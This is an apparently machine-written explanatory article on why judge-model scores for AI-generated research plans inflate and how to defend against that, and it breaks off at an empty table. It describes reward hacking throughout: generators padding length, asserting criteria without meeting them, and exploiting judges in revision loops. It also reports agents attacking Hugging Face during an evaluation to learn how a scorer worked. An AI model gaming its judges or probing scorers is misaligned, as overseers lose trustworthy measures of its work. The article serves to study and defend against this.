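# Keeping scores for AI-generated plans honest: hidden criteria, held-out judges, ensembles, red-teaming and expert audits

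## How plans are scored, and why selection inflates the score

Language models now write research plans, which set out the hypothesis, method, experiments and resources for pursuing a research goal. The surest test of a plan is to carry it out, but this is seldom practical because experiments are slow and expensive. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) notes that in medicine, nobody can build a faithful simulator for testing plans either. Plans also have no answer key. *PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a computer can automatically check a mathematical answer or a program but not a plan, and that experts cannot review plans as fast as training requires.

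Developers therefore have a second language model, the judge, score the plans that the first model, the plan generator, writes. They use the scores to choose among plans or to train the generator. But scores used this way tend to rise faster than the plans improve.

### From a goal to a score

*Idea2Plan* (Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical way to score plans. Its benchmark, Idea2Plan Bench, starts from 200 papers accepted at ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. A language model extracts from each paper a short research idea and a rubric, a list of criteria, phrased as yes/no questions, that any sound plan for that idea should satisfy. The generator writes a plan from the idea, and the judge receives the plan and the rubric and marks each criterion as met or not met.

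One of the ideas concerns jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its safety training. The goal is to find out whether the answers that a jailbreak extracts are any use. The researchers would train models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, jailbreak those models, and measure how far their performance drops. Here are four of the criteria, with the judge's verdicts on a plan that GPT-5 wrote:

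| Criterion | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The plan notes that existing evaluations count successful bypasses and neglect what the model can still do afterwards | Met |
| The plan trains the model to refuse, using pairs of prompts and refusals | Met |
| The plan analyses how the loss of usefulness varies with the difficulty of the task | Not met |
| The plan deals with the risk that attackers misuse the evaluation | Met |

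The plan scores 0.75 on these four criteria alone. (The benchmark's full score is the average of the shares of criteria met in each of the plan's five sections.) The third verdict seems debatable, because the plan did propose an optional comparison to see whether jailbreaks harm multi-step reasoning more, and another careful grader might have accepted that.

A number like this is a proxy score, which developers optimise as a stand-in for the quality they want. To check it, they need a gold score from a source they trust more. Huang and colleagues judged manual grading of every plan "prohibitively expensive", so they had human experts grade ten. Their best judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, reached an F1 of 0.91 against those grades. (F1 accounts for both criteria wrongly granted and criteria wrongly refused; marking at random gave 0.49.) That is good agreement on a small sample, but the ten plans had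 not been selected for high scores from the judge, which would have been a harder test.

### How a score exerts pressure

The simplest use of a score is best-of-*n*, which means generating *n* plans for the same goal and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. The generator doesn't change, so all the selection pressure comes from the number of candidates.

In reinforcement learning, the generator writes many plans, the judge scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the generator's weights to make plans like the high-scoring ones more probable. After enough rounds, even a single new plan reflects the judge's preferences. Wang and colleagues, for instance, sample eight plans per question and reward each by how far its rubric score is above or below the average of the eight. They repeat this for 100 or 200 steps, depending on model size.

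Developers can also repeatedly feed the judge's comments back to the generator and ask for a revision. Each round moves the text towards whatever the judge rewards, even though no weights change.

To compare amounts of pressure, researchers often use the KL divergence, which measures how far the generator's output distribution has moved from that of the starting model. Each plan that the optimised system produces has a ratio between its probability now and its probability under the starting model. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio, and it is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-*n* it depends only on *n*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use the formula log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which gives about 3.6 for 100 candidates. This means a typical winner is about 37 times as probable under best-of-100 as under the plain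 generator.

Training algorithms often subtract a penalty for this distance from the reward, as Wang and colleagues do, to keep the generator from drifting too far. However, Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* to get the same effect, so a given distance does not mean the same amount of pressure under both methods.

### Random error and the best of 100 plans

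Suppose a judge's score is the plan's true quality plus an error unrelated to anything in the plan. The same plan might have scored a little higher or lower on another run, or with the question worded differently. These errors cancel out across all plans, but the winners' scores are too high on average because a plan is more likely to win if the error raises its score.

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) described this effect for decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the highest. They showed that the chosen option should be expected to fall short of its estimate even if every estimate is unbiased. With three options of equal value, and estimates whose errors have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate overshoots by 0.85 on average. The overshoot falls to 0.54 when the true values lie one standard deviation apart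 and to 0.07 when they lie three apart, according to the corrected figures in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007). A judge's highest score is therefore most inflated when a generator's plans have become so alike that their true values barely differ.

For a larger pool of 100 plans, suppose that true quality and the judge's error are independent standard normal variables, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the score is their sum. Variances add, so the score has variance 2 and standard deviation 1.41. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.55. Quality and error each contribute half of the variance in the scores, so each also accounts for half of the winner's expected score. The winner's expected quality is therefore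 about 1.77, and the other 1.77 is inflation.

Halving the error's standard deviation to 0.5 reduces the error variance to 0.25 and the total variance to 1.25, of which quality makes up 80%. The winner's expected score drops to 2.80, but its expected quality rises to 2.24. The inflation is now 0.56, less than a third of what it was.

| Standard deviation of the judge's error | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected quality | Inflation | Share of the possible gain |
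|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 4.49 | 45% |
| 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 | 89% |
| 0 | 2.51 | 2.51 | 0 | 100% |

The last column gives the winner's gain in quality as a share of the gain a perfect judge would have achieved. In this model the share equals the correlation between score and quality, so published correlations give a quick estimate of it, provided they are measured among plans for the same goal. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) studied a judge that chose among four chatbot answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 overall but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt, because much of the overall agreement reflected differences between prompts. The normal model would predict 27% of the possible gain. Landesberg measured 21%, and tied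 scores, which the judge gave in 67% of pairs, probably explain part of the shortfall. The study used chat answers rather than plans, but the reasoning carries over. A judge that overrates every plan for a goal by the same amount raises the scores without changing which plan is chosen.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the inflation directly. They had language models rewrite their own instructions, four rewrites at a time, and kept the best one whenever it beat the current instructions on a small set of test questions. They then compared the final score on that set with accuracy on 600 questions not used in the selection. With 16 questions in the selection set, the score was 13 to 20 percentage points too high. With 256, it was 1 to 5 points too high. The calculation predicts a drop, because sixteen times as many questions cut the standard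 deviation of a fresh measurement's error to a quarter. The tasks had known answers, so the noise came from the small number of questions, whereas plan scores also contain noise from the judge's opinion.

If the size of a random error is known, the inflation is easy to correct. In the first example, the correction is to halve the winning score. Smith and Winkler recommend using Bayesian methods to make such adjustments, which they call "disciplined skepticism". The correction removes the inflation from the reported score, but if the judge is equally noisy on every plan, the same plan still wins.

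### Errors that a generator can produce on purpose

With random error of this kind, choosing from more candidates still improves the winner's expected quality. In the first example, going from 100 candidates to 1,000 raises the winner's expected score from 3.55 to 4.58 and its expected quality from 1.77 to 2.29, though the gap between the two widens. Gao and colleagues prove more generally that if quality and error are independent and normally distributed, expected quality always increases with the score.

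Their experiments gave a different result. They used reward models, which are judges trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. A large reward model provided the gold score, and smaller ones trained on its verdicts provided the proxy score. As the researchers optimised harder against the proxy, the gold score rose at first and later fell. Over-optimisation is the stage where the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score stalls or falls.

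A different kind of error is needed to explain this, one tied to a feature of the text. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the data that trained the judge, the judge will keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. A generator can easily make every plan longer, sacrificing things that matter. It can do this without any intention to deceive, because search or training will settle on any feature that raises the score. The size of this exploitable error depends on how hard one optimises, so no fixed correction removes it.

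A generator can raise a research plan's score in several ways without improving the plan. In the older datasets that Wang and colleagues examined, between 11.9% and 34.1% of the rubric criteria could be inferred from the question alone, so a generator could earn credit by paraphrasing the question. A generator can also assert that its plan meets a requirement without showing how. *IdeaAnchor* (2026), a system that trains models to propose research ideas, warns its judge against accepting such assertions and tells it to check whether, how and why the plan meets each criterion. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 and o4-mini scored higher when allowed to write longer plans. Some of the extra text may have added substance, but a list of yes/no questions also rewards a plan for mentioning more things.

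An example from outside planning shows more clearly how far this can go. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a judge trained with two rewards, one for writing critiques similar to human ones and one for its outcomes. Late in training, the judge began to repeat identical critiques, and its similarity reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

Revision loops can produce the same split without any training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 edit college application essays for five rounds on the advice of a judge that was also GPT-3.5. The judge gave the edited essays much higher scores than human raters did, and the human scores fell in the last round. A copy of the judge that saw one essay at a time, without the history, gave scores close to the human ones, so the inflation came from the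 loop and not simply from how the model rates essays. The effect was weaker in GPT-4. Both models are now old, but *COBALT* (2026) still found a considerable number of such cases in newer models, which it tested on coding tasks with faulty feedback.

Random error can also lower quality. Gao and colleagues' proof assumes that the error is well-behaved. If a judge occasionally makes enormous mistakes, the winner of a very large pool will usually be a plan it badly overrated. The winner's expected quality then falls back towards the average, though independent error cannot push it below. Noise can also degrade plans in revision loops. Hu and Tang show that if every proposed change is slightly harmful and each round uses fresh test questions, noise alone will let some changes through, and performance drifts down even though each accepted change scores as a gain. They saw such a decline in exploratory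 runs, but not in their preregistered ones. When the winner of a fixed pool turns out worse than an average plan, exploitable error remains the explanation.

### Where the defences act

Five defences act at different points between the goal and the final choice. Hiding the criteria comes first. The generator receives the goal but not the rubric, so it has less to paraphrase. In an ensemble, several judges score each plan, and the proxy score drops where they disagree. Red-teaming deliberately attacks the top-ranked plans before anyone accepts them. A held-out judge scores the plans that come out of training or selection, and its scores never feed back into that process. In an expert audit, human experts rescore a chosen sample of the plans that the judge has already scored, to measure the judge's error.

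## Hiding the scoring criteria from the generator

A developer can keep four things from a plan generator: the criteria, their weights, the judge's instructions and the judge's identity. The criteria would show the generator what to mention, and the weights would show which mentions add most to the score. The instructions can be just as useful. Wang and colleagues, for example, tell their judge to deny credit for a criterion if the plan is too brief compared with a reference answer, so a generator with access to this instruction could improve its score by writing at length. The judge's identity is useful if that model has known preferences, such as for a certain layout.

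Secrecy works much better against a model that only reads a prompt than against one that the developer trains on the resulting rewards.

### Reading a prompt and learning from rewards

A generator with fixed weights receives the goal and writes a plan, which the judge then scores against the rubric. The plan can reflect what judges of research plans usually look for, but the generator receives no information about this particular rubric before writing. Best-of-100 can still select a plan that happens to exploit the judge. However, choosing one plan from 100 conveys at most log₂ 100, or 6.6, bits of information about the rubric, and the generator retains none of it for the next goal.

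Training removes this barrier. Suppose a generator writes eight plans for one goal, and the rubric has ten criteria of equal weight. All eight plans meet the same five criteria, and two also happen to include a section on limitations, which meets a sixth. Six plans score 0.5 and two score 0.6. GRPO, the training algorithm that Wang and colleagues use, subtracts the group's average (0.525) from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation (0.043). The two plans with a limitations section get +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. The update therefore makes text like those two plans more probable, and the generator will write limitations sections more often without ever having read the criterion. Hiding the weights wouldn't have prevented this. If the criterion had counted for 1% of the score instead of 10%, dividing by the smaller standard deviation would have produced the same +1.73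 and −0.58.

A single update is weak evidence, because the two winning plans probably share other features too. Over many updates, the coincidences cancel out and the features that the judge consistently rewards remain. The generator mostly learns criteria that many rubrics share. A criterion written for one goal affects the rewards only when that goal comes up, perhaps once or twice in a run, whereas a criterion about clarity or organisation may recur in thousands of rubrics. Wang and colleagues apply seven general criteria to every plan and give them 30% of the reward, so these are the easiest to learn. Goel and colleagues also reward their planner with scores from a rubric it never reads, so their planner could learn criteria in the same way.

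Wang and colleagues saw signs of this in research plans. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, in two stages. In the first, self-distillation, a copy of the model reads the rubric and the generator learns to match the copy's word-by-word predictions. In the second, the rubric's scores serve as rewards. On ResearchPlanGen-ML, a set of machine-learning research goals, the second stage raised the average rubric score from 6.75 to 8.37 out of 100. Three language models also compared the plans from each stage with the untrained model's, without a rubric. But in these comparisons, the generator's overall win rate fell from 73.6% after the first stage to 68.2% after the second. Its win rate for novelty rose from 63.2% to 80.0%, but for scientific soundness it fell from 72.0% to 62.1%.

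Wang and colleagues give two reasons. Most of their criteria concern the novelty of the method, so training rewarded novelty most, and the model learned to write longer plans that matched more criteria. The judge's hidden instruction against brevity may have helped make the plans longer. This comparison involved no human experts, but it concerns plans, unlike most of the evidence on rubric training.

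### Leaks through the goal, the feedback and the judge

The goal can reveal the criteria, even to a generator with fixed weights. This happens easily when a developer has a language model extract both from the same passage of a paper. Wang and colleagues drew them from different parts when they built the PaperGym dataset. A model first summarises each paper under four headings: research goal, background, method and experimental design. It writes the question from the goal and background, and the reference answer from the method and experimental design. Another model then drafts ten criteria from the question alone and ten from the question and reference answer, merges duplicates and keeps the ten most important.

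To measure how much the questions still revealed about the scoring criteria, Wang and colleagues gave a language model each question with its rubric and asked, for every criterion, whether it "can be directly inferred from the question alone". Criterion leakage is the share of criteria for which the model answers yes.

| Dataset | Content | Criterion leakage |
|---|---|---|
| PaperGym-20k | Research plans, for training | 3.73% |
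| PaperGym-Innov | Research plans, for testing methods | 4.71% |
| PaperGym-Design | Research plans, for testing experimental design | 4.97% |
| HealthBench | Medical questions | 11.90% |
| RubricHub Science | Science questions | 17.39% |
| ResearchQA | Scholarly questions | 19.22% |
| ResearchPlanGen-ML | Machine-learning research goals | 31.29% |
| ResearchPlanGen-ArXiv | Research goals from preprints | 34.10% |

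The two worst figures come from the older datasets of research goals. The comparison may make PaperGym look slightly better than it is, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash both wrote PaperGym's criteria and judged the leakage. The measure also covers only what a reader can infer from the question, so it misses how many criteria a well-informed generator could guess because they apply to almost any plan.

It is less clear how much the lower leakage improves training. Wang and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-1.7B on PaperGym and another on RubricHub Science, then had language models compare plans from both copies and the untrained model for 685 research goals. The PaperGym copy won 58.1% of the comparisons and the RubricHub copy won 28.2%. But the datasets differ in much more than leakage. RubricHub Science includes questions such as the probability of a certain die roll, which are poor practice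 for planning research. The experiment also used only self-distillation, which gives the copy the rubric anyway, so it didn't test whether a generator rewarded on low-leakage criteria games them less.

Scores returned during revision also leak information about the criteria. If a generator adds a section on controls and its score rises from 0.5 to 0.6 on a ten-item rubric, it has probably found a criterion. Written feedback reveals more. Wang and colleagues' judge states a reason before each verdict, and passing those reasons to the generator would almost disclose the rubric. People exploit the same kind of leak. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) mentions a project that collected data from the public to reverse-engineer the secret formula of SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring system. AI agents may also look for the scorer itself. METR's *Brief independent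 investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that an attack by OpenAI agents on the AI company Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity evaluation, "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer".

Developers can reduce the leak by withholding scores until the final version. If the generator needs comments to revise, those comments can come from a different judge with different criteria.

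Finally, a generator can exploit a judge without seeing its criteria if the two share the same habits. Wang and colleagues' generators, which have 4 and 8 billion parameters, receive their rewards from frozen copies of the models they started as. If the original model tends to mistake a confident assertion for a worked-out method, the generator will probably write such assertions and the judge will probably accept them. Concealing the judge's identity does not prevent this. Using a judge from another model family removes the shared habits, but the new judge has habits of its own, which the generator can still discover through training. In the CHERRL experiments, researchers plant known biases in a judge and detect when a generator exploits them.

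### Changing the criteria at every step

Training can teach the generator whatever the judge rewards consistently, so a developer can make the rewards less consistent. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) remove a random part of the rubric from the reward at each training step. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes to answer medical and science questions, not to write research plans, with GPT-4o mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the models on questions from other benchmarks. The gold score came from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rather than from experts.

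The judge still marks every criterion in one call, so the method adds no judging cost. The reward then counts only the criteria that remain:

masked reward = Σ *mₖwₖsₖ* / Σ *mₖwₖ*

Here *sₖ* is 1 if the judge marks criterion *k* as met and 0 if not, *wₖ* is the criterion's weight, and *mₖ* is 1 if the criterion stays in and 0 if it drops out. The mask is the list of *mₖ* values. Suppose a rubric has six criteria of equal weight, and an answer meets the three about style but none of the three about content. Its full score is 0.5. If three of the criteria drop out, the answer scores 1 when only the style criteria remain, 0 when only the content criteria remain, and something in between when a mixture remains.

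All the answers to a question at a given step must share one mask. Otherwise two identical answers could score 1 and 0, and the training algorithm would reinforce one and discourage the other. Sharing the mask also gives every score in the group the same denominator, which cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the developer doesn't have to decide how to rescale the shortened rubric.

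Dropout changes the noise in the reward but leaves its average direction almost unchanged. If a fraction *f* of the criteria drops out, each criterion's expected contribution shrinks by the same factor, 1 − *f*. Suppose one answer leads its group by 0.6 because of a single criterion, and another leads by 0.6 because of six criteria worth 0.1 each. If each criterion has an even chance of dropping out, both leads average 0.3. But the lead that depends on one criterion is either 0.6 or 0, with a standard deviation of 0.3, while the broader lead has a standard deviation of 0.12. Reinforcement is therefore more erratic for a shortcut that satisfies one criterion than for an answer that is better in many ways.

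Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism. It also suggests that dropout should only slow the shortcut's spread. There is no reason to expect the spread to stop, because the shortcut still raises the score on average.

Economists have studied a similar trade-off in pay. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, consider an agent who has two tasks and knows which is easier. Leaving the agent unsure which task will pay more reduces the temptation to neglect the harder one, but it makes the agent's income riskier. For a generator, the corresponding drawback would be slower learning from noisier rewards. This effect seems small here. Late in training, the 8B model's score on the full rubric for its medical training questions was 97.6% with half the criteria dropped and 98.0% without dropout.

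The table gives the 8B results on the test questions. An overclaim is a criterion that the training judge marks as met but the gold judge does not.

| Benchmark | Criteria dropped | Best gold score | Average gold score, steps 400–600 | Overclaims, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.4% |
| Medical | About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 38.9% |
| Medical | About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 37.2% |
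| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| Science | About 30% | 69.4% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

With half the criteria dropped, the late average was 2.0 points higher on the medical benchmark (before rounding) and 7.0 points higher on the science one. The best score barely changed on the medical benchmark and rose by 2.3 points on the science one. All three science runs peaked near step 200 and then declined. The gold score fell 21.5 points by step 600 without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. So dropout slows the decay more than it raises the best result. It is most useful to a developer who can't see the gold score and so can't tell when to stop training. A developer who could see it could stop the science run without dropout at its peak and have a model at 67.5%, ten points above the late average with dropout.

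Without dropout, answers late in training consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit. By step 600, dropping half the criteria had raised the share of comparison criteria that the gold judge accepted in science answers from 41.9% to 55.9%. On the medical criteria for communication, the share hardly changed (35.4% and 35.9%).

Most of these figures come from single training runs, so the smaller gains are less certain. Yang and colleagues repeated only one dropout run, with the 4B model on medical questions, and the two late averages were 26.2% and 23.1%. This 3.1-point difference is larger than the 2.0-point medical gain at 8B. The science result is more convincing because both dropout rates helped at all three model sizes, by 2.1 to 7.0 points.

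Dropping about 60% of the criteria left the medical score 0.5 points below that of the ordinary run. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the remaining criteria being too few to cover everything that makes an answer good. This is plausible, though a half-point difference could be chance.

Yang and colleagues also tried the opposite approach, a method called POW3R that gives more weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differ most. These may be the same criteria that the generator is learning to game. The late gold score was 27.0%, 1.2 points below ordinary training, and overclaims rose to 42.2%. The researchers used a simplified version of POW3R in a single run, so the result is inconclusive evidence against reweighting as a defence.

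Random dropout is less effective when several criteria reward the same point. For example, a medical rubric for a question about the age at which children get nursemaid's elbow, an elbow injury, has three criteria about the injury becoming rare after age five. If each criterion is independently dropped half the time, at least one still rewards the point seven times in eight. Block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and keeps or drops each group as a whole, so the point goes unrewarded about half the time.

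At the same dropout rate, block dropout raised the late gold score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points across the two benchmarks and three model sizes. The 2.8-point gain is fragile. It comes from the 4B model on the medical benchmark, where Yang and colleagues ran both versions twice and compared the later pair. In the earlier pair, block dropout scored 1.1 points lower.

### What secrecy costs

The goal given to the generator should state practical limits, such as a laboratory's fixed budget or inability to work with animals. A plan that ignores these limits is useless, but the generator cannot meet a requirement it hasn't been told about, and losing points on a hidden criterion won't help it do better. The criteria for judging how well the plan deals with the limits can still be hidden.

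Some hidden requirements are not legitimate. The rubric on nursemaid's elbow, for example, also requires a section titled "Upper Age Limit". A generator could satisfy this only by luck, and revealing the requirement would raise the score without improving the answer, so the criterion should be deleted.

Low leakage can create a milder form of the same problem. PaperGym takes many of its criteria from the method that one paper used, although a research question usually allows several good methods. GPT-5.1 scores 36.6 and 34.1 on PaperGym's two test sets but 76.5 on ResearchQA. PaperGym's difficulty and strict grading may explain most of the difference, but some of the lost points could be for choices that nobody could have inferred from the question.

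Strategic classification is the study of rules, such as a bank's test for loans, that people try to satisfy by changing the information they are judged on. Ghalme and colleagues formalize the harm that secrecy can do by comparing a bank that publishes its rule with one that leaves applicants to estimate it from other people's results. They define the "price of opacity" as the bank's error rate under secrecy minus its error rate under disclosure, so a positive value means that secrecy makes the bank's decisions worse.

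For example, suppose that applicants with a score of 0 or more will repay, and that anyone can inflate their score by up to 2 points. A bank that expects this sets its threshold at 2, which only people who will repay can reach. If the threshold is public, the bank makes no errors. Now suppose it is secret and applicants believe it is 1.8. Those below 1.8 inflate their scores no further than that, those between 1.8 and 2 leave theirs alone, and the bank rejects them all. If scores follow a standard normal distribution, 48% of all applicants would have repaid but are rejected because they guessed the threshold 0.2 too low.

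Ghalme and colleagues prove that hiding the scoring rule raises the bank's error rate whenever the share of people whose outcome changes is more than twice the error rate under disclosure. In an experiment based on 20,222 loan records, hiding the rule raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had few examples to learn from, and still by about 4 when each had 4,096. Hiding the rule can also lower the error rate, because applicants' mistakes sometimes correct the bank's.

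*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies a rule that changes over time. People don't know the current rule, so they respond to a weighted average of past rules, in which each rule counts γ times as much as the next. In the worst cases, secrecy multiplies the number of mistakes by a factor that grows like 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. A generator trained on earlier rewards is in a similar position when the criteria change, because its behavior reflects the old criteria.

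These results apply only partly to plan scoring. The bank in Ghalme and colleagues' model has already raised its threshold to allow for gaming, but few rubric judges do the same. Publishing an ordinary rubric could therefore do more harm than publishing the bank's rule. On the other hand, the applicants' changes are pure gaming, whereas a generator that learns it must include a control group may write a better plan.

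Whether disclosure helps may also depend on how capable the generator is. Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, argues that students who find learning costly learn more if they know what the exam covers, while a more loosely defined test suits advanced students. Wang and colleagues' results fit this pattern. For their smallest model, self-distillation, in which a copy of the model reads the rubric, raised the average score on five benchmarks by 3.0 points, compared with 0.3 for training on rewards alone. For the 8B model, each method added 2.1 points. The smallest model's larger gain from self-distillation may not be due to disclosure alone, because self-distillation also gives the generator feedback on every word, while reward training gives it one score per plan.

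## Judges kept out of the optimisation loop

A generator can learn from its rewards what a judge overrates, even when the criteria are hidden. A held-out judge can reveal this but not prevent it. Its scores never reach the generator, so the generator cannot learn from them what that judge overrates. If the training judge's scores keep rising and the held-out judge's do not, the generator has probably learned to exploit the training judge's errors without writing better plans. Goel and colleagues saw the two scores diverge at about step 120 while training their research planner.

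Comparing a held-out judge's scores with the training judge's works only if the held-out judge gives no reward, comes from another model family, is at least as strong as the training judge, and scores the same outputs at fixed intervals.

### What each condition prevents

A model can learn to exploit any judge that contributes to its reward, even one that supplies only a tenth of it. A held-out judge's scores can also influence training indirectly, for instance if a developer uses them to choose which run to continue or how to reword the training judge's instructions. Each such decision exerts far less pressure than a reward does, but the pressure accumulates over repeated decisions.

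A judge tends to overrate outputs from models in its own family. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had twelve models grade one another's outputs against criteria that a program could also check, such as whether a text avoids commas. Some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass an output that failed a criterion if they had written it themselves. On programming problems, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failing outputs as other models', even though 97% of its verdicts were correct, the highest share of any judge. Judges showed a similar preference for other models from their own family.

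*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) separated judges' preference for their own model family from real differences in quality. For answers from each of four families of open models, it compared the support from that family's own judge with the average support from the other three. The family's own judge was more favorable in all four cases, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Judges also tended to prefer text they found easy to predict. Allowing for this shrank the family effect by 61%, so familiarity may explain much of it.

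The held-out judge should also come from a different family than the training judge, because related judges may overrate the same things. Even unrelated judges share many errors, which also limits ensembles. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) report a possible example in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the study that introduced CHERRL. They trained a small model with a judge that gave a bonus for self-praise. The model scored 23.7 on an instruction-following benchmark, compared with 33.3 after training without the bonus. But on Arena-Hard, where an outside language model compares answers in pairs, it scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 without the bonus. The researchers suspect that the outside judge favoured the same features as the biased one. Arena-Hard also uses different questions, though, so it may measure a different skill.

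A held-out judge that is weaker than the training judge may accept the same empty assertions, or its scores may be too noisy to show a decline. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared eight judges. When they swapped the order of two answers, the smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, changed its verdict 32% of the time, while four MiniMax models did so 12% to 15% of the time. However, no upgrade from one MiniMax release to the next significantly improved accuracy, and no judge led on all four datasets. Developers should therefore test candidate judges against expert verdicts on plans rather than assume the latest model is the strongest.

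Both judges need to score the same plans because otherwise a gap between their scores may only reflect differences in the plans. Scoring at fixed intervals matters because it is hard to predict when exploitation will start. In the CHERRL runs where it occurred, it began between step 68 and step 478, and in all but one of them the shortcut became at least 40% more common within the next 100 steps. A developer who checks only at the end will see the damage but won't know when exploitation began.

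The judge's version and instructions should stay fixed too. Yang, Hou and Yang point out that replacing a judge can change an answer's score even when the answer is the same. Developers who save the plans from every check can rescore them all with a new judge if the provider withdraws the old one.

### A training judge checked by a panel of three

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI tested this arrangement in detail in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions, not to write plans. The training used either a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, or a strong one, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. They trained one copy of the model for each judge and subject, with all other settings the same. On answers from the model before this training, the weak judge agreed with the majority of a reference panel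 on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% of both.

The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, all from different companies. Every 25 training steps, it graded the generator's answers to the same 300 test questions per subject, using the training judge's rubrics and grading instructions. The reward never included the panel's grades.

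The researchers wanted to know how much of what the generator had just learned was spurious. They defined the exploitation rate as

exploitation rate = Σ *wₖNₖJₖ* / Σ *wₖNₖ*

Here *wₖ* is the weight of criterion *k*. *Nₖ* is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not at the previous check, and 0 otherwise. *Jₖ* is 1 if all three panel judges reject the criterion, and 0 otherwise. The sums run over all criteria for all test questions. The rate is therefore the weighted share of new credits that are overclaims, where a credit counts as an overclaim if all three panel judges reject the criterion.

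Suppose the training judge credits criteria A, B and C at one check and A, B, D, E, F and G at the next. The new credits are D, E, F and G. All three panel judges reject D and E, two reject F, and none rejects G. With equal weights, the exploitation rate is 2/4, or 50%. F does not count because the panel is divided. If D had three times the weight of each other criterion, the rate would be 4/6, or 67%.

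| Training judge | Medical answers | Science answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the panel unanimously rejected about two-thirds of the new credits. The panel's score for the answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36, while the training judge's score peaked at or near the end. The researchers repeated this run with 14- and 32-billion-parameter generators. Both scored higher with the panel than the 7-billion-parameter model, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

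HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics, showed the same pattern. The generator trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The generator trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed near that score.

Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that a strong judge reduces exploitation but does not eliminate it. The steady rates under the strong judge may overstate the remaining exploitation, because random judging errors also produce incorrect new credits. Suppose a judge wrongly credits 50 of 1,000 criteria at each check, a different 50 every time, and correctly gives new credit for another 150. Then 50 of the 200 new credits are wrong, and the exploitation rate is 25% even though the generator has exploited nothing. Random errors are a less likely explanation for the rise under the weak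 judge, so the trend in the rate is more informative than its level.

The panel can also be wrong. The researchers compared the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject, using macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for passes and fails. The panel members scored between 79 and 81. Of the training judges, the stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 80, and GPT-4o mini scored 76 on medicine and 75 on science. By this measure, the panel was no better than the stronger training judge. The graded answers came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not from a generator trained to please a judge, so the panel's accuracy may differ on optimised answers. Requiring all three judges to reject a criterion makes the exploitation rate conservative, but it can still miss errors that they share. Both training judges and one panel member are OpenAI models, so they probably share some errors.

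Each configuration also had only one training run, so the study cannot show how much the results would vary by chance. A panel can probably check a medical fact more reliably than it can judge whether an untried method in a research plan will work.

### How judges give undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 incorrect credits across the four main runs. They had GPT-5.4 describe why the training judge went wrong in each case and a smaller model sort the descriptions into categories. Three kinds of failure recurred. The table uses invented plan criteria to show what each would look like in plan scoring.

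| Failure | Share of cases | Invented plan criterion | What the plan contains when the judge wrongly gives credit |
|---|---|---|---|
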